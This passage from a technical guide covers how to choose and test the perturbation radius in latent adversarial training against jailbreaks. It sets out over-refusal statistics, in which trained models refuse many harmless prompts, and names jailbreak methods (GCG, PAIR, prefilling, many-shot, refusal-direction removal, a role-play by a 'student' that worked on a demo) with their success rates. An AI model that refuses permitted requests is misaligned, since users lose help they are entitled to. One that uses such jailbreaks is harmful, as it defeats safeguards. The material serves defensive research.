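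Incoherent replies cause a worse problem, because a model so damaged by training that it answers everything with garbled text could get perfect scores for both safety and over-refusal. Its replies to harmless requests contain no refusal phrases, so string matching counts them all as compliance. Hand grading under the XSTest rules might not help much, because those rules count any direct attempt at an answer as compliance, however inaccurate or irrelevant. The model's replies to harmful requests contain no dangerous content, so a grader that checks for such content marks them as safe. A developer comparing several radii might therefore pick this model as the best.

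Refusal and safety scores alone can make a method look successful even when it has damaged a model's fluency and capability. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, Goyal and Daumé tried to reduce over-refusal in several models through steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations while it runs. In Qwen-2.5-7B, one method raised the perplexity of ordinary answers from about 3.8 to 16 and cut MMLU accuracy from 62% to 33%. Yet compliance with harmless but suspicious-looking prompts rose from 84% to 88%, and the safety score on harmful prompts rose from 88% to 93%. Damaged text is a plausible explanation for these improvements, though Goyal and Daumé don't claim that it caused them.

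The opposite can happen with a grader that counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. Suppose an attack on 100 harmful requests produces 10 harmful answers, 50 refusals and 40 garbled replies. The attack success rate is 10% if garbled replies count as safe, 17% if the grader leaves them out, and 50% if everything except a refusal counts as a success. This may partly explain why *PandaGuard* (2025) found consistently higher success rates with a judge based on refusal phrases than with judges based on language models.

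Language-model judges are only a partial solution. In *PandaGuard* they agreed with each other only moderately. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) compares common judges on four models derived from Mistral-7B and finds that how much the judges differ depends on the model. A judge's bias might therefore not cancel out even in a comparison of two versions of one model trained at different radii. After reading replies, Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that, in some cases, most of the attacks their judge labelled successful had failed. Xhonneux and colleagues found the opposite error, with their classifier labelling harmful answers safe. They graded one type of attack by hand because some replies were so unlike human text that the classifier was unreliable on them.

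The best way to avoid miscounting incoherent replies is to give them their own category. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) uses four labels for human grading: refusal, harmful compliance, non-harmful compliance and incoherent. The results of its automatic check for incoherence need human review, though. In a pilot with 100 replies, the check flagged six, none of which the human graders had labelled incoherent.

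### How many prompts a test needs

The original Phi-3-mini answered 39 of the 40 HARMLESS requests, which gives a 95% confidence interval for its true answer rate of 87% to almost 100% (Wilson's method). The model trained with CAPO answered 36 (77% to 96%), and the one trained with CAT answered 26 (50% to 78%). The original model's interval overlaps with CAPO's but not with CAT's, so this test establishes that CAT increased refusals but not that CAPO did. Forty prompts are enough to detect a drop as large as CAT's, but too few to reliably distinguish two neighbouring radii, which will usually differ by much less.

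To detect a fall from p₁ to p₂ in the share of prompts answered, with an 80% chance of success and the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about

n = 7.85 · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

prompts, if the two models get different ones. For a two-point fall from 90% to 88%, n is about 3,800. From 98% to 96% it is about 1,100, and for an exam score that falls from 60% to 58% it is about 9,500.

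Giving both models the same prompts reduces the number of prompts needed, because only those on which the models differ provide information about the change in refusal rate. If a share s of the prompts change from answered to refused or from refused to answered, the number needed is about 7.85·s/(p₁ − p₂)². Suppose the larger radius changes 4% of all prompts from answered to refused and 2% from refused to answered. Then s is 6%, and about 1,200 prompts are enough to detect the net change of two percentage points. If s is 10% and the net change is the same, about 2,000 are needed.

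MT-Bench has only 80 tasks. If grades vary from task to task with a standard deviation of 2.5, which is a guess, the difference between two models' average grades has a margin of error of almost 0.8. This calculation ignores the fact that both models answer the same tasks, which should make the margin smaller. Zephyr's loss of 1.77 is well outside the margin of 0.8, but Phi-3-mini's loss of 0.75 with CAT is just inside it.

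More prompts don't reduce the variation between training runs. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B three times with LAT and report an average MMLU score of 61.3% with a standard error of 0.9 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.6 points between runs. Two runs at the same radius would often differ by two points by chance. Detecting a real two-point difference between radii would take about ten runs at each, even with an unlimited number of exam questions. An estimate from three runs is rough, but ordinary refusal training of the same model varied by less than 0.1 points, so the adversary may be making the results unstable.

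### A minimum test set

A developer comparing radii needs at least the following, with the same prompts, system prompt and generation settings for every model:

- A control trained at ε = 0, and at least three training runs for the control and for each radius that is still a serious candidate. Without the control, the effects of fine-tuning look like effects of the radius.
- All of MMLU, about 14,000 questions, with and without the chat format. The score without it shows whether the model has kept its knowledge. The score with it, counting refusals separately, shows how much of that knowledge a user can get.
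- A task with written answers that a program can check, such as the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. It catches errors that build up over a long answer, and it needs no judge.
- The 250 safe questions of XSTest and the hard prompts of OR-Bench, together with the harmful prompts that accompany each. These are the harmless requests that a larger radius is most likely to affect, and the harmful ones expose a model that has simply stopped refusing.
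- About 2,000 everyday harmless requests, half of them phrased like the harmful training data and half phrased differently. This is enough to detect a two-point change when up to a tenth of the replies change, and the two halves reveal a model that reacts to grammar.
- MT-Bench with both parts of each task, because it grades the quality of long answers and allows comparison with published results. The number of refusals should accompany the average.
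- Perplexity under a fixed outside model, and the share of repeated four-token sequences, for the answers to the everyday requests. Both take little computation, and each catches damage that the other misses.
- At least 100 replies from each model, read by people who don't know which radius produced them. Half should be replies to attacks, since that is where a grader can mistake broken text for safety.

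## Running a radius sweep and reading the trade-off curve

Testing one trained model measures the losses at only one radius. To choose a radius, a developer has to do a radius sweep, which means running the same tests on several models that differ only in the size of the perturbations used to train them. The sweep can also show that no radius works, because every radius large enough for safety degrades the model too much.

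### Setting the target and the budget first

Before training any models, the developer should write down a safety target and limits on how much worse the model may get in other ways. The target might be at most 5% success for the strongest attack left out of training. The limits are set relative to the model trained at ε = 0, and might allow a drop of 1.5 points on MMLU and a rise of 3 percentage points in refusals. A developer who sets these limits after seeing the results can easily choose ones that a favourite radius meets.

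The target for attack success has to include the grader used to measure it. Sheshadri and colleagues scored their attacks with two automatic graders, StrongReject and HarmBench. On a Llama-2-7B model trained with embedding perturbations, PAIR succeeded 3.0% of the time according to StrongReject and 17.7% according to HarmBench. This model would meet a 5% target under StrongReject but miss it under HarmBench.

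Each cost needs its own limit. Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Personality Alignment*, tried many settings for a method related to LAT that trains on statements about personality. For one version, they picked the most robust model whose MMLU score had dropped by no more than 15%. The Llama-3-8B model they chose scored 0.607 on MMLU, down from 0.630, but its MT-Bench score fell from 0.794 to 0.467. Even a three-point limit on the MMLU drop would not have ruled out this model.

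Assogba and colleagues use a stricter rule to compare jailbreak defences. For a given limit v, they choose the setting with the highest safety score among those where no single measure of utility falls by more than v. They measure utility with MMLU, IFEval (a test of instruction-following) and a fluency rating from a language model. They repeat this for values of v from 0.05 to 1, which shows how much safety each increase in v adds. They apply the rule to defences whose strength they can adjust without retraining, but it works equally well for a set of radii.

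### Training the models

The radii should be fractions of the median activation norm, spaced by a constant factor, for example 2.5%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. Side effects can worsen abruptly as the radius grows, so the developer should add intermediate radii wherever two neighbours give very different results. The largest radius should be one that the developer expects to have unacceptable side effects. If its side effects turn out to be acceptable, the sweep hasn't found the largest usable radius.

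Everything except the radius should stay the same, including the data, the perturbed layers, the weight on the benign loss and the number of training steps. Training length alone can move a model far along the trade-off curve. Le and colleagues trained two Llama-3-8B models on personality statements, using the same data and system prompt. The model trained for 11 steps scored 0.734 on MT-Bench, and the one trained for 18 steps scored 0.467. A developer who trained for longer at larger radii could easily mistake a drop like this for an effect of the radius.

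The adversary's step size is an exception because it has to grow with ε. With k steps of length 2ε/k, the adversary can travel up to 2ε, which is enough to reach the boundary and then move along it. The developer should also log the norm that the perturbation reaches in every run and plot the results against both that norm and ε.

Fixed settings also make larger radii look worse than they would with their own tuning if the developer tuned the learning rate and the benign loss at a small radius. A reasonable compromise is to run the whole sweep with fixed settings, then retune the two or three most promising radii separately. The developer can use the sweep to estimate the effect of the radius and the retuned runs to estimate the best result available at each of those radii.

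Besides the run at ε = 0, the sweep needs a control that adds random perturbations with the same norm as the adversary's perturbations actually reach, as Casper and colleagues did in all their experiments. If the random and adversarial runs lose the same amount of capability but only the adversarial run resists attacks, choosing the directions adversarially has added robustness without further loss of capability. If only the adversarial run loses capability, the adversarial directions probably cause the loss, since random noise of the same size doesn't reduce capability.

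A sweep of six radii, including zero, with three random seeds each takes 18 runs. Sheshadri and colleagues report that each of their training runs took less than 12 hours and that most of their experiments used a single GPU. With one GPU per run, the sweep would take under 216 GPU-hours. Le and colleagues report LAT runs of 45 to 90 minutes, which would bring the total down to 27 hours or less. The random controls add to this, but testing may well take more compute than training. A developer can screen all the models with attacks that need less compute and run GCG only on the radii that pass.

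The radius with the best score in a sweep usually scores well partly by chance, especially when several radii have similar scores. The developer should test it again on new prompts, and ideally with an attack that wasn't used to choose it.

### The decision rule

Let A(ε) be the success rate of the strongest attack on a model trained at radius ε, and let t be the target. Let Cⱼ(ε) be the j-th cost and bⱼ the limit on it. The two radii that matter are

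smallest useful radius = min { ε : A(ε) ≤ t }

largest affordable radius = max { ε : Cⱼ(ε) ≤ bⱼ for every j }

If attack success only falls and side effects only worsen as the radius grows, the developer can compare the smallest radius that meets the safety target with the largest that keeps lost capability, over-refusal and lost fluency within set limits. If the first is no larger than the second, at least one radius does both. Real training may not follow this pattern. At a very large radius, for example, the model may fail to learn any resistance and so keep most of its ability. That radius would stay within the limits on side effects but miss the safety target, so the developer should confirm that at least one tested radius meets every requirement.

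The numbers in the following example are invented. Radii and the perturbation norms actually reached are percentages of the median activation norm. Changes in MMLU, refusal rate and MT-Bench are measured from the run at ε = 0. The target is 5% attack success. The largest acceptable changes are a loss of 1.5 points on MMLU, 3 percentage points of extra refusals and a loss of 0.3 on MT-Bench's ten-point scale.

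| ε | Reached norm | Strongest attack succeeds | MMLU | Extra refusals | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 38% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 24% | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 5% | 5% | 11% | −0.4 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| 10% | 9% | 4% | −0.9 | 2.4 | −0.2 |
| 20% | 14% | 2% | −1.3 | 7.0 | −0.5 |
| 40% | 14% | 2% | −1.4 | 7.2 | −0.5 |

The developer can use a radius of 10%, which is the smallest useful radius tested and also the largest acceptable one. If the developer had set a limit only on the drop in MMLU, all six radii would have looked acceptable, including two that make the model refuse 7% more harmless requests.

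The last two rows describe almost the same training run, because the adversary stopped at a norm of 14% in both, so they don't show that the side effects level off beyond a radius of 20%. To measure the side effects of a 40% radius, the developer would have to strengthen the adversary's search and train again.

The answer also depends on how certain the developer wants to be. If 4% means 12 successes in 300 attempts, the 95% confidence interval extends up to 6.9%. A developer who wants that upper limit below 5% would have to reject the 10% radius, unless a test with about 1,850 prompts again gave 4%. The 20% radius meets this requirement, since 6 successes in 300 give an upper limit of 4.3%, but it exceeds the budget. Without the larger test, this developer would find none of the six models acceptable.

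Plotting attack success, capability loss, over-refusal and fluency loss against the reached norm shows where the limits lie. Plotting attack success against one of the other three measures gives a trade-off curve, which joins the models that no other model beats on both measures. The trade-off curve is better for comparing LAT with another defence, but each point needs a label giving the radius that produced it.

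### Casper and colleagues' sweeps

Casper and colleagues ran LAT at several radii on three tasks and tested each run at several points during training. They compared LAT with random latent perturbations and with adversarial training on inputs (pixels for images, embeddings for text). They summarised each method by the area under its trade-off curve, which is larger when the method gives more robustness for the same clean performance.

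For images, they planted eight trojans in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. They then fine-tuned it for one epoch on clean ImageNet data and tested it against the trojans and 18 kinds of attack not used in training. Every point on the trade-off curves came from LAT. Its improvement in area was 68% greater than that of input-space training for both the new attacks and the trojans triggered by a small patch, but only 1.5% greater for trojans triggered by natural features of an image.

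The text classifier was DeBERTa-v3-large, trained to recognise descriptions of people getting hurt. The trojans here were eight mislabelled sentences, each repeated 250 times in the training data. LAT's improvement in area was 1.1% greater for attacks written by people and 1.0% greater for trojans. LAT did best near the bend in the curve, where a model keeps most of its clean performance and is still fairly robust, though it wasn't best everywhere. A developer with a limited budget would normally want a model from that part of the curve.

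The text-generation experiments measured Llama-2-7B's losses on desirable text, undesirable text and trojans. On Anthropic's dataset of preferred and rejected chat replies, the losses on desirable and undesirable text lay almost on a straight line for every method. Making the model worse at producing rejected replies also made it worse at producing preferred ones, probably because the two kinds of reply are very similar. No choice of radius could improve that trade-off. On BeaverTails, which labels replies as harmful or harmless, LAT gave a better trade-off than embedding perturbations for undesirable text but a worse one for trojans.

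These sweeps show little about the effect of ε because the plots pool radii, training checkpoints and two ways of measuring distance, and the paper doesn't give the values of ε. A model might be near the robust end of a curve because of a large radius or because of longer training. The areas are also hard to compare between tasks because they depend on the range of clean performance that each curve covers.

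The image results also show why a sweep needs attacks unlike the ones used in training. Most of the checkpoints trained against small pixel changes were less robust to the 18 unfamiliar attacks than the model was before that training. A developer who tested only small pixel changes might have considered the training a success.

In a separate experiment on the text classifier, Casper and colleagues compared layers and set the bound to a fixed proportion of the activation norm in each batch. They averaged three runs per layer and got the best results from layer 3 of 24. Fixing the layer and varying the proportion instead would be close to the sweep described above.

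### Seven Gemma models and two conflicting accounts

Xhonneux and colleagues varied the radius ε more directly. They trained seven versions of Gemma-2B with CAPO, with ε between 0.00125 and 0.3 and β between 0 and 0.5. (With a smaller β, training pushes for a stronger preference for the safe answer.) They plotted MMLU against the GCG loss, which is the model's loss on the harmful answer under a GCG attack. A high loss means the attack failed, and a loss near zero means the model became almost certain to give the harmful answer.

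The main text reports a clear trade-off between robustness and utility. The models ranged from robust ones with no utility to less robust ones that were slightly more useful than the original. According to the text, a larger ε or a smaller β makes the model more robust and less useful.

In the appendix, the effect of β is the same, but the effect of ε is reversed. As ε rises from 0.0125 to 0.1, the GCG loss drops from about 14.9 to nearly 0, while MMLU rises from 0 to about 0.39. This would mean that a larger radius removes the model's robustness and restores its usefulness.

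Other runs in the paper support the main text. CAPO barely changed GCG's success rate on Gemma without an adversary, but cut it from 70% to 17.5% with one, at a radius that the hyperparameter table lists as ε = 0.1. If the appendix were right, the model would have no protection at ε = 0, extreme protection at 0.0125 and almost none at 0.1, yet the paper also reports a fairly robust model at 0.1.

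The appendix may have its endpoints reversed, but swapping them would put MMLU at 0 for ε = 0.1, whereas the main Gemma model trained at that radius scores 37.5%. Both scores could be right if the runs used different values of β. A score of 0 is strange either way, because guessing gives about 25%. Resolving this would require the scores and settings of the seven models. Without them, the sweep is evidence that some settings destroy Gemma's usefulness, but it can't show at what radius this happens.

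Seven models are also too few to separate the effects of two settings unless one setting stays fixed while the other varies. The same paper compares CAPO with and without an adversary, which is simpler and may be more informative. The table shows each version's changes from the original model in percentage points. ARC-Challenge is a harder set of school science questions than ARC-Easy.

| Model and adversary | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | GCG success |
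|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, none | −0.1 | +10.7 | −2.5 |
| Gemma-2B, ten steps | −1.4 | −4.4 | −52.5 |
| Gemma-2B, one step of size ε | −2.5 | −5.0 | −62.5 |
| Phi-3-mini, none | −4.1 | −5.9 | +2.5 |
| Phi-3-mini, ten steps | −2.2 | −5.3 | −25 |

The adversary provides the protection on both models, since training without one changed GCG's success rate by only one request in 40. Compared with the run without an adversary, the ten-step adversary lowered Gemma's scores by 1.3 points on MMLU and 15 on ARC-Challenge, but it did not lower Phi-3-mini's. The one-step adversary, which always moves to the edge of the ball, gave Gemma the lowest attack success rate and the largest drops in score. This fits a trade-off governed by the norm the perturbation reaches, although the one-step and ten-step versions differ by only four requests on GCG.

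### Jailbreak results at a tuned radius

Sheshadri and colleagues used sweeps to pick a radius for each experiment, and their main results are for models trained at that radius. The table gives their averages over three seeds for Llama-3-8B. The last column shows refusal training combined with adversaries at the embeddings and at four later layers. Prefilling means writing the start of the model's answer and letting the model continue. AutoPrompt is an older gradient-based search for adversarial tokens. The many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of harmful requests and compliant answers, and here it also includes a GCG string.

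| Measure | Original | Refusal training | With adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.638 | 0.639 | 0.613 |
| MT-Bench, first part only | 0.839 | 0.836 | 0.829 |
| Benign requests answered | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Direct request succeeds | 0.086 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| PAIR succeeds | 0.089 | 0.143 | 0.033 |
| Prefilling succeeds | 0.488 | 0.135 | 0.068 |
| AutoPrompt succeeds | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
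| GCG succeeds | 0.197 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| Many-shot succeeds | 0.165 | 0.033 | 0.000 |

Refusal training alone, the closest thing here to a control at ε = 0, accounts for about five-sixths of the fall in prefilling success, and the adversaries account for the rest. Refusal training alone made the model more vulnerable to PAIR, and only the version with adversaries improved on the original. The adversaries also account for the whole loss of 2.6 points on MMLU. Of this model's success rates for PAIR and prefilling, one is above 5% and the other is below, so a developer who needed both below 5% would have to reject it and try a larger radius or a different setup.

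The combined training makes it hard to tell how much of the cost comes from the later layers. We can make a partial comparison for Llama-2-7B, which Sheshadri and colleagues also trained with embedding perturbations alone. Adding the later layers lowered the MT-Bench score from 0.622 to 0.586. It also raised the share of benign requests answered from 94.4% to 96.2%, but that difference is within the variation between seeds. They also report a better MMLU score with the later layers.

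The trade-off also depends on whether the perturbations are targeted or untargeted. In an extra experiment on Llama-3-8B, untargeted perturbations harmed general performance less than targeted ones. They gave similar or slightly weaker protection against most attacks, but much weaker protection against prefilling and GCG. A comparison of radii therefore has to use the same kind of perturbation throughout.

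These results show what a developer can achieve with LAT after some searching, but not how much a larger radius would harm the model. A search for a good trade-off avoids radii that badly damage the model, so the published side effects would probably look small even if doubling the radius had ruined it. Side effects at the selected radius underestimate those a developer might see while looking for it, or after raising ε to meet a stricter target.

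### The cost of unlearning

Comparing a LAT model with the original model, rather than with one trained by the same method without LAT, can also overstate the capability lost to LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security, then tested it on multiple-choice questions where guessing gives 25%. One of their methods was gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on selected texts. It cut the biology score from 62.5% to 37.4% on its own and to 26.9% with LAT. It also lowered the score on AGIEval, a collection of exams written for people, from 39.5% to 30.2% on its own and to 32.1% with LAT. Because gradient ascent alone lowered the AGIEval score even more, the drop of more than seven points with LAT is not evidence that LAT reduced capability.

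Adding LAT to RMU, the method that scrambles activations on hazardous texts, lowered the computer security score from 28.4% to 24.4%, as intended, but also lowered MMLU by 1.2 points and AGIEval by 2.1.

A developer who set the safety target on these scores alone would probably choose too small a radius, because the forgotten knowledge came back easily. Sheshadri and colleagues retrained each model up to 20 times on the same two examples of hazardous text. For the models unlearned with gradient ascent, this brought the biology score back to 63.0% without LAT and 55.4% with it. Averaged over both methods and both subjects, retraining closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model when LAT wasn't used and 59.9% when it was, so even the tuned radius left much of the knowledge recoverable. The target for unlearning should therefore limit the score after retraining.

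### LAT in other researchers' hands

Researchers who propose a competing defence often use LAT as a baseline. They have less reason than LAT's developers to tune it carefully, so their results give some idea of what happens when the radius isn't well chosen. Le and colleagues tested LAT on the same two Llama models. In the table, "clean" is the share of harmless requests the model answered, and the last row is the highest success rate among six attacks.

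| Measure | Llama-3-8B: original | LAT | Llama-2-7B: original | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| MMLU | 0.630 | 0.613 | 0.464 | 0.438 |
| GSM8K | 0.754 | 0.458 | 0.244 | 0.077 |
| MT-Bench | 0.794 | 0.763 | 0.632 | 0.189 |
| Strongest attack succeeds | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

The Llama-2 model answered only 13% of harmless requests, so its resistance to attacks means very little. Yet it lost only 2.6 points on MMLU, the same as the Llama-3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues describe as having minimal side effects. The Llama-3 model in this test kept most of its MMLU and MT-Bench scores but lost 39% of its score on GSM8K, where it has to write out its solutions. If the original LAT experiments had included GSM8K, the side effects might have looked larger.

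The two groups report very different results for Llama-2. Sheshadri and colleagues report that their model answered 96.2% of benign requests and scored 0.586 on the first part of MT-Bench, where the model Le and colleagues tested scored 0.238. A larger radius could explain the gap, but Le and colleagues don't give ε for their LAT baseline, and the tests also differed. They list a long, cautious system prompt for LAT, of the kind that made Llama-2-70B refuse many safe questions in tests by Röttger and colleagues. Even the original Llama-2-7B answered only 78% of harmless requests in Le and colleagues' test, compared with 97.6% in Sheshadri and colleagues' test. The prompt can't easily explain the whole gap, because the original model kept a normal MT-Bench score.

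The groups agree better on Llama-3, both reporting an MMLU score of 0.613 after LAT. This suggests that they used similar training or even the same model, since Sheshadri and colleagues released theirs. Yet one group found that the model answered 99.8% of benign requests, and the other found 92%. With a limit of three percentage points of extra refusals, the model would pass on one set of harmless prompts and fail on the other.

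Le and colleagues also report that the model refused 99.6% of OR-Bench's hard prompts with LAT and 97.3% with their own method. They don't report the original model's rate. Both figures are too close to 100% for the benchmark to show how much LAT increased refusals.

Assogba and colleagues tested LAT and their own defence against 13 jailbreaks on four models, using the same LAT settings for each model. On Llama-3.1-8B, LAT was about as safe as their method but clearly less useful. On the two Gemma-2 models and Qwen-2.5-7B, LAT was safer than their method was at any setting. They describe LAT as having a "fixed operating point", whereas their defence has adjustable strength.

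That description fits one trained model better than it fits LAT as a method. They tried many settings of their own defence but only one of LAT, so the comparison shows a curve for their defence and a single point for LAT. Training LAT at several radii would have produced a curve too, though each point would have required a new training run. Without that curve, a reader can't tell whether LAT's lower utility on Llama-3.1-8B comes from the method or from a radius and search that suited the other models better.

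### Model size and deployment

The language models in these experiments have between 2 and 9 billion parameters. Sheshadri and colleagues name this as a limitation, and Xhonneux and colleagues say they lacked the compute to try models with 70 billion or more. The results therefore provide no direct evidence about how much a given radius degrades the much larger models that companies sell.

The closest these studies come to deployment is a public chat demo of the Llama-3-8B model that Sheshadri and colleagues trained with LAT. They describe it as a research demo, not a product with every available safeguard. The model had resisted nearly all GCG attacks, and they found it relatively hard to jailbreak by hand, but they succeeded by posing as a student who had heard about a crude weapon in history class and wanted to know how people make one.

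A developer of a large model could run the full sweep on a small model from the same family, then train the large model at only the two or three best relative radii. This would save a lot of compute, since each run at 70 billion parameters needs roughly nine times as much as a run at 8 billion. The method assumes that the best relative radius is similar at both sizes. The developer can check this only partly, by seeing whether capability, over-refusal, fluency and attack success follow the same pattern across those few radii as in the small model.

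## Lowering the cost at a given radius

When a sweep finds no radius that makes the model safe with acceptable side effects, the developer can change other parts of the training. Most published tests of such changes use a single radius, so they show how to get a better model at that radius. Developers mostly have to infer from how a change works whether it would also make the side effects of a larger radius acceptable.

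### Keeping the model close to the original

The benign loss can be supervised, training the model on fixed answers to harmless prompts, or it can be a KL penalty. With p for the trained model's next-token probabilities and p₀ for the original model's, the penalty at each position in the harmless text is

Σ p₀(t) · log( p₀(t) / p(t) )

where the sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary.

At the start of training the two models are identical, so the KL penalty and its gradient are both zero. The penalty acts only once the defence loss begins to change the model's predictions. A supervised loss is above zero from the start and pulls the model toward the writing in the dataset. Several LAT projects take their harmless conversations from UltraChat, which ChatGPT generated, so supervised training on them would change a Llama model's style even without an adversary.

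Sheshadri and colleagues generally got better results with the KL penalty. Hu and colleagues cite that finding and use the penalty in both their own method and the CAT model they compare it with, but the CAT model's compliance on XSTest still dropped sharply. The penalty protects behaviour only on prompts like those in the harmless set, and a harmless set of ordinary conversations contains few requests that sound dangerous.

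The KL penalty also preserves the original model's faults, including any unnecessary refusals of prompts in the harmless set. It compares the two models on existing text rather than on text the trained model writes, so it can miss errors that build up over a long answer.

At a larger radius, the developer can raise the weight on the KL penalty. This may limit the damage, but it also holds back the changes that make the model robust.

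### The mix of data and the loss cut-offs

Developers use very different ratios of harmless to harmful data. Xhonneux and colleagues used seven harmless examples for every harmful one, and Hu and colleagues used equal numbers. Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, count 165,297 harmless prompts and 4,947 harmful ones in standard targeted LAT, or about 33 to 1. These projects differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show which ratio is best.

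If the total loss sums over examples, doubling the number of harmless examples strengthens the benign loss as much as doubling its weight. Unlike a higher weight, the extra examples can also cover more kinds of request. A few hundred harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones may therefore reduce over-refusal more than thousands of additional ordinary conversations would.

Xhonneux and colleagues used loss cut-offs to keep the away loss from dominating training, but Hu and colleagues removed them and found that robustness improved. These findings are compatible. Removing a cut-off should add robustness because it lets training keep widening the model's margin of safety, and the KL penalty may have prevented the damage that Xhonneux and colleagues saw. Hu and colleagues don't report a run that separates the effect of removing the cut-offs from the effect of the KL penalty.

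They also weighted the two terms of the defence loss differently for different models. The toward and away terms had equal weight for Llama-3-8B, but weights of 0.7 and 0.3 respectively for Qwen2.5-14B. A lower away weight applies throughout training, so it still helps at a large radius, where a cut-off takes effect late.

### Limiting the direction of the perturbation

A perturbation ball sets the same limit in every direction, although only some directions affect whether the model refuses. An adversary confined to a few directions can move much further without making harmful and harmless prompts hard to tell apart.

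Suppose that a harmful prompt and a harmless one differ by 8 along the direction that controls refusal and by 6 in other directions, so the distance between them is √(8² + 6²) = 10. An adversary that can move the harmful prompt by up to 9 in any direction can bring it within 1 of the harmless one, which nearly breaks the overlap condition. An adversary that can move it only along the refusal direction can't bring it closer than 6, so the model can still use the other differences to tell the prompts apart.

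A full ball of radius 9 also includes perturbations of length 9 in every other direction. Training against it makes the model less sensitive to all these directions, including those that ordinary tasks depend on. By contrast, removing one direction in a model of width 4,096 leaves the other 4,095 unchanged.

However, this training provides no direct protection against attacks that work through other directions. It can still cause over-refusal when a harmless prompt differs from a harmful one mainly along the direction the adversary removes.

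### ReFAT: removing the refusal feature

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) developed a method of this kind, ReFAT, in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*. They define the refusal feature at each layer as the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones, measured at the last token. During training, they remove this feature from the model's activations on a share of the harmful prompts and train the model to refuse anyway. They recompute the feature every four steps from 32 prompts of each type, because training changes the activations.

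ReFAT's training objective subtracts the whole refusal feature, so there is no need to choose a radius or search for a perturbation. The feature's length is the distance between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Lin and colleagues measured a distance of about 75 at the last layer of Llama-3-8B, more than twelve times the bound of 6 that some LAT runs use.

The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B. The last row shows an attack that removes the refusal direction while the model runs.

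| Measure | Original | Refusal training | CAT | LAT | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.24 | 6.85 | 6.94 | 6.54 | 6.98 |
| MMLU | 65.9 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 65.2 |
| XSTest requests answered | 97.2% | 96.4% | 96.6% | 98.0% | 97.6% |
| GCG succeeds | 27.1% | 28.3% | 11.8% | 9.1% | 13.3% |
| PAIR succeeds | 29.9% | 29.1% | 16.1% | 20.7% | 11.5% |
| Removing refusal succeeds | 53.3% | 50.8% | 36.5% | 45.0% | 10.4% |

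Compared with refusal training on the same data, ReFAT scored slightly higher on all three measures of usefulness and cut GCG's success rate by more than half. On Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, it matched refusal training on MMLU, while GCG's success rate fell from 57.5% to 16.6% on Mistral-7B and from 54.7% to 11.6% on Gemma-7B. The comparison with LAT is weaker because Yu and colleagues tested a model released by Sheshadri and colleagues, which was trained on different data.

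ReFAT also uses much less compute than CAT and LAT. It adds about half a forward pass to each ordinary training step, whereas Yu and colleagues count 11 forward and 11 backward passes per step for the other two.

Their evidence that the refusal feature is close to the worst possible perturbation is less convincing. They compared it with 99 random directions of equal length and found that the feature was usually among the most harmful when taken from one of the last few layers. But random directions are nearly always weak, so the test would need to compare the feature with a direction found by gradient search. They have better evidence that real attacks rely on the feature, since restoring it while the model processed successful jailbreaks sharply reduced the success of all four attacks they tested.

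Some attacks still succeeded against the ReFAT model. Yu and colleagues show GCG prompts that made it answer in Italian or very colloquial English, and it complied. They had computed the refusal feature from ordinary English instructions, so they suggest using more varied instructions.

The XSTest results probably understate over-refusal. Yu and colleagues trained on 150 XSTest prompts and tested on another 100. The original model already answered 97% of those 100, whereas Hu and colleagues report 66% for the same model on XSTest, so Yu and colleagues' test left little room to see a difference between defences.

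### LATPC: selected dimensions and a correction afterwards

ReFAT led to many more refusals in a different test. In *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) used 130 suspicious-looking but harmless prompts from OR-Bench. The original Llama-3-8B refused 10.0% of them. ReFAT raised this to 29.2%, untargeted LAT to 37.2% and targeted LAT to 44.6%.

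These figures support the idea that perturbing along one direction has milder side effects than perturbing in every direction, but ReFAT left models very vulnerable to an "adaptive attack" that combines a prompt template with a random search over tokens. The attack succeeded on 88.1% of HarmBench requests against ReFAT and on 12.9% against targeted LAT. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, it succeeded about two-thirds of the time against both, so the advantage of perturbing within the full ball may not be general.

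Yi and colleagues' own method, LATPC, refines ReFAT's perturbation. For each coordinate of the activations, they calculate how much the difference between harmful and harmless prompts varies from pair to pair. In the coordinates where it varies least, they subtract the average difference, multiplied by a strength λ, and they leave the other coordinates unchanged. Robustness improved as they included more coordinates in the perturbation, up to about 80%, and then got worse. The perturbation at each layer still follows a single direction.

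The strength λ plays a similar role to the radius. Yi and colleagues found that setting it too high raised the perplexity of the model's answers, so a large perturbation can still reduce fluency even when its direction is well chosen.

LATPC's other part corrects over-refusal while the model runs. At each layer, a linear classifier estimates the probability that a prompt is a harmless one that the model tends to refuse, rather than an ordinary harmless one. If that probability exceeds a fixed threshold, the method shifts the activations by the smallest amount that brings it down to the threshold. The table shows the share of the OR-Bench prompts that each model refused.

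| Model | Original | ReFAT | LATPC without correction | LATPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.0% | 29.2% | 52.3% | 26.2% (elsewhere 36.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | 22.5% | 45.7% | 83.1% | 45.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 13.1% | 23.8% | 48.5% | 33.1% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.5% | 31.0% | not reported | 29.7% |

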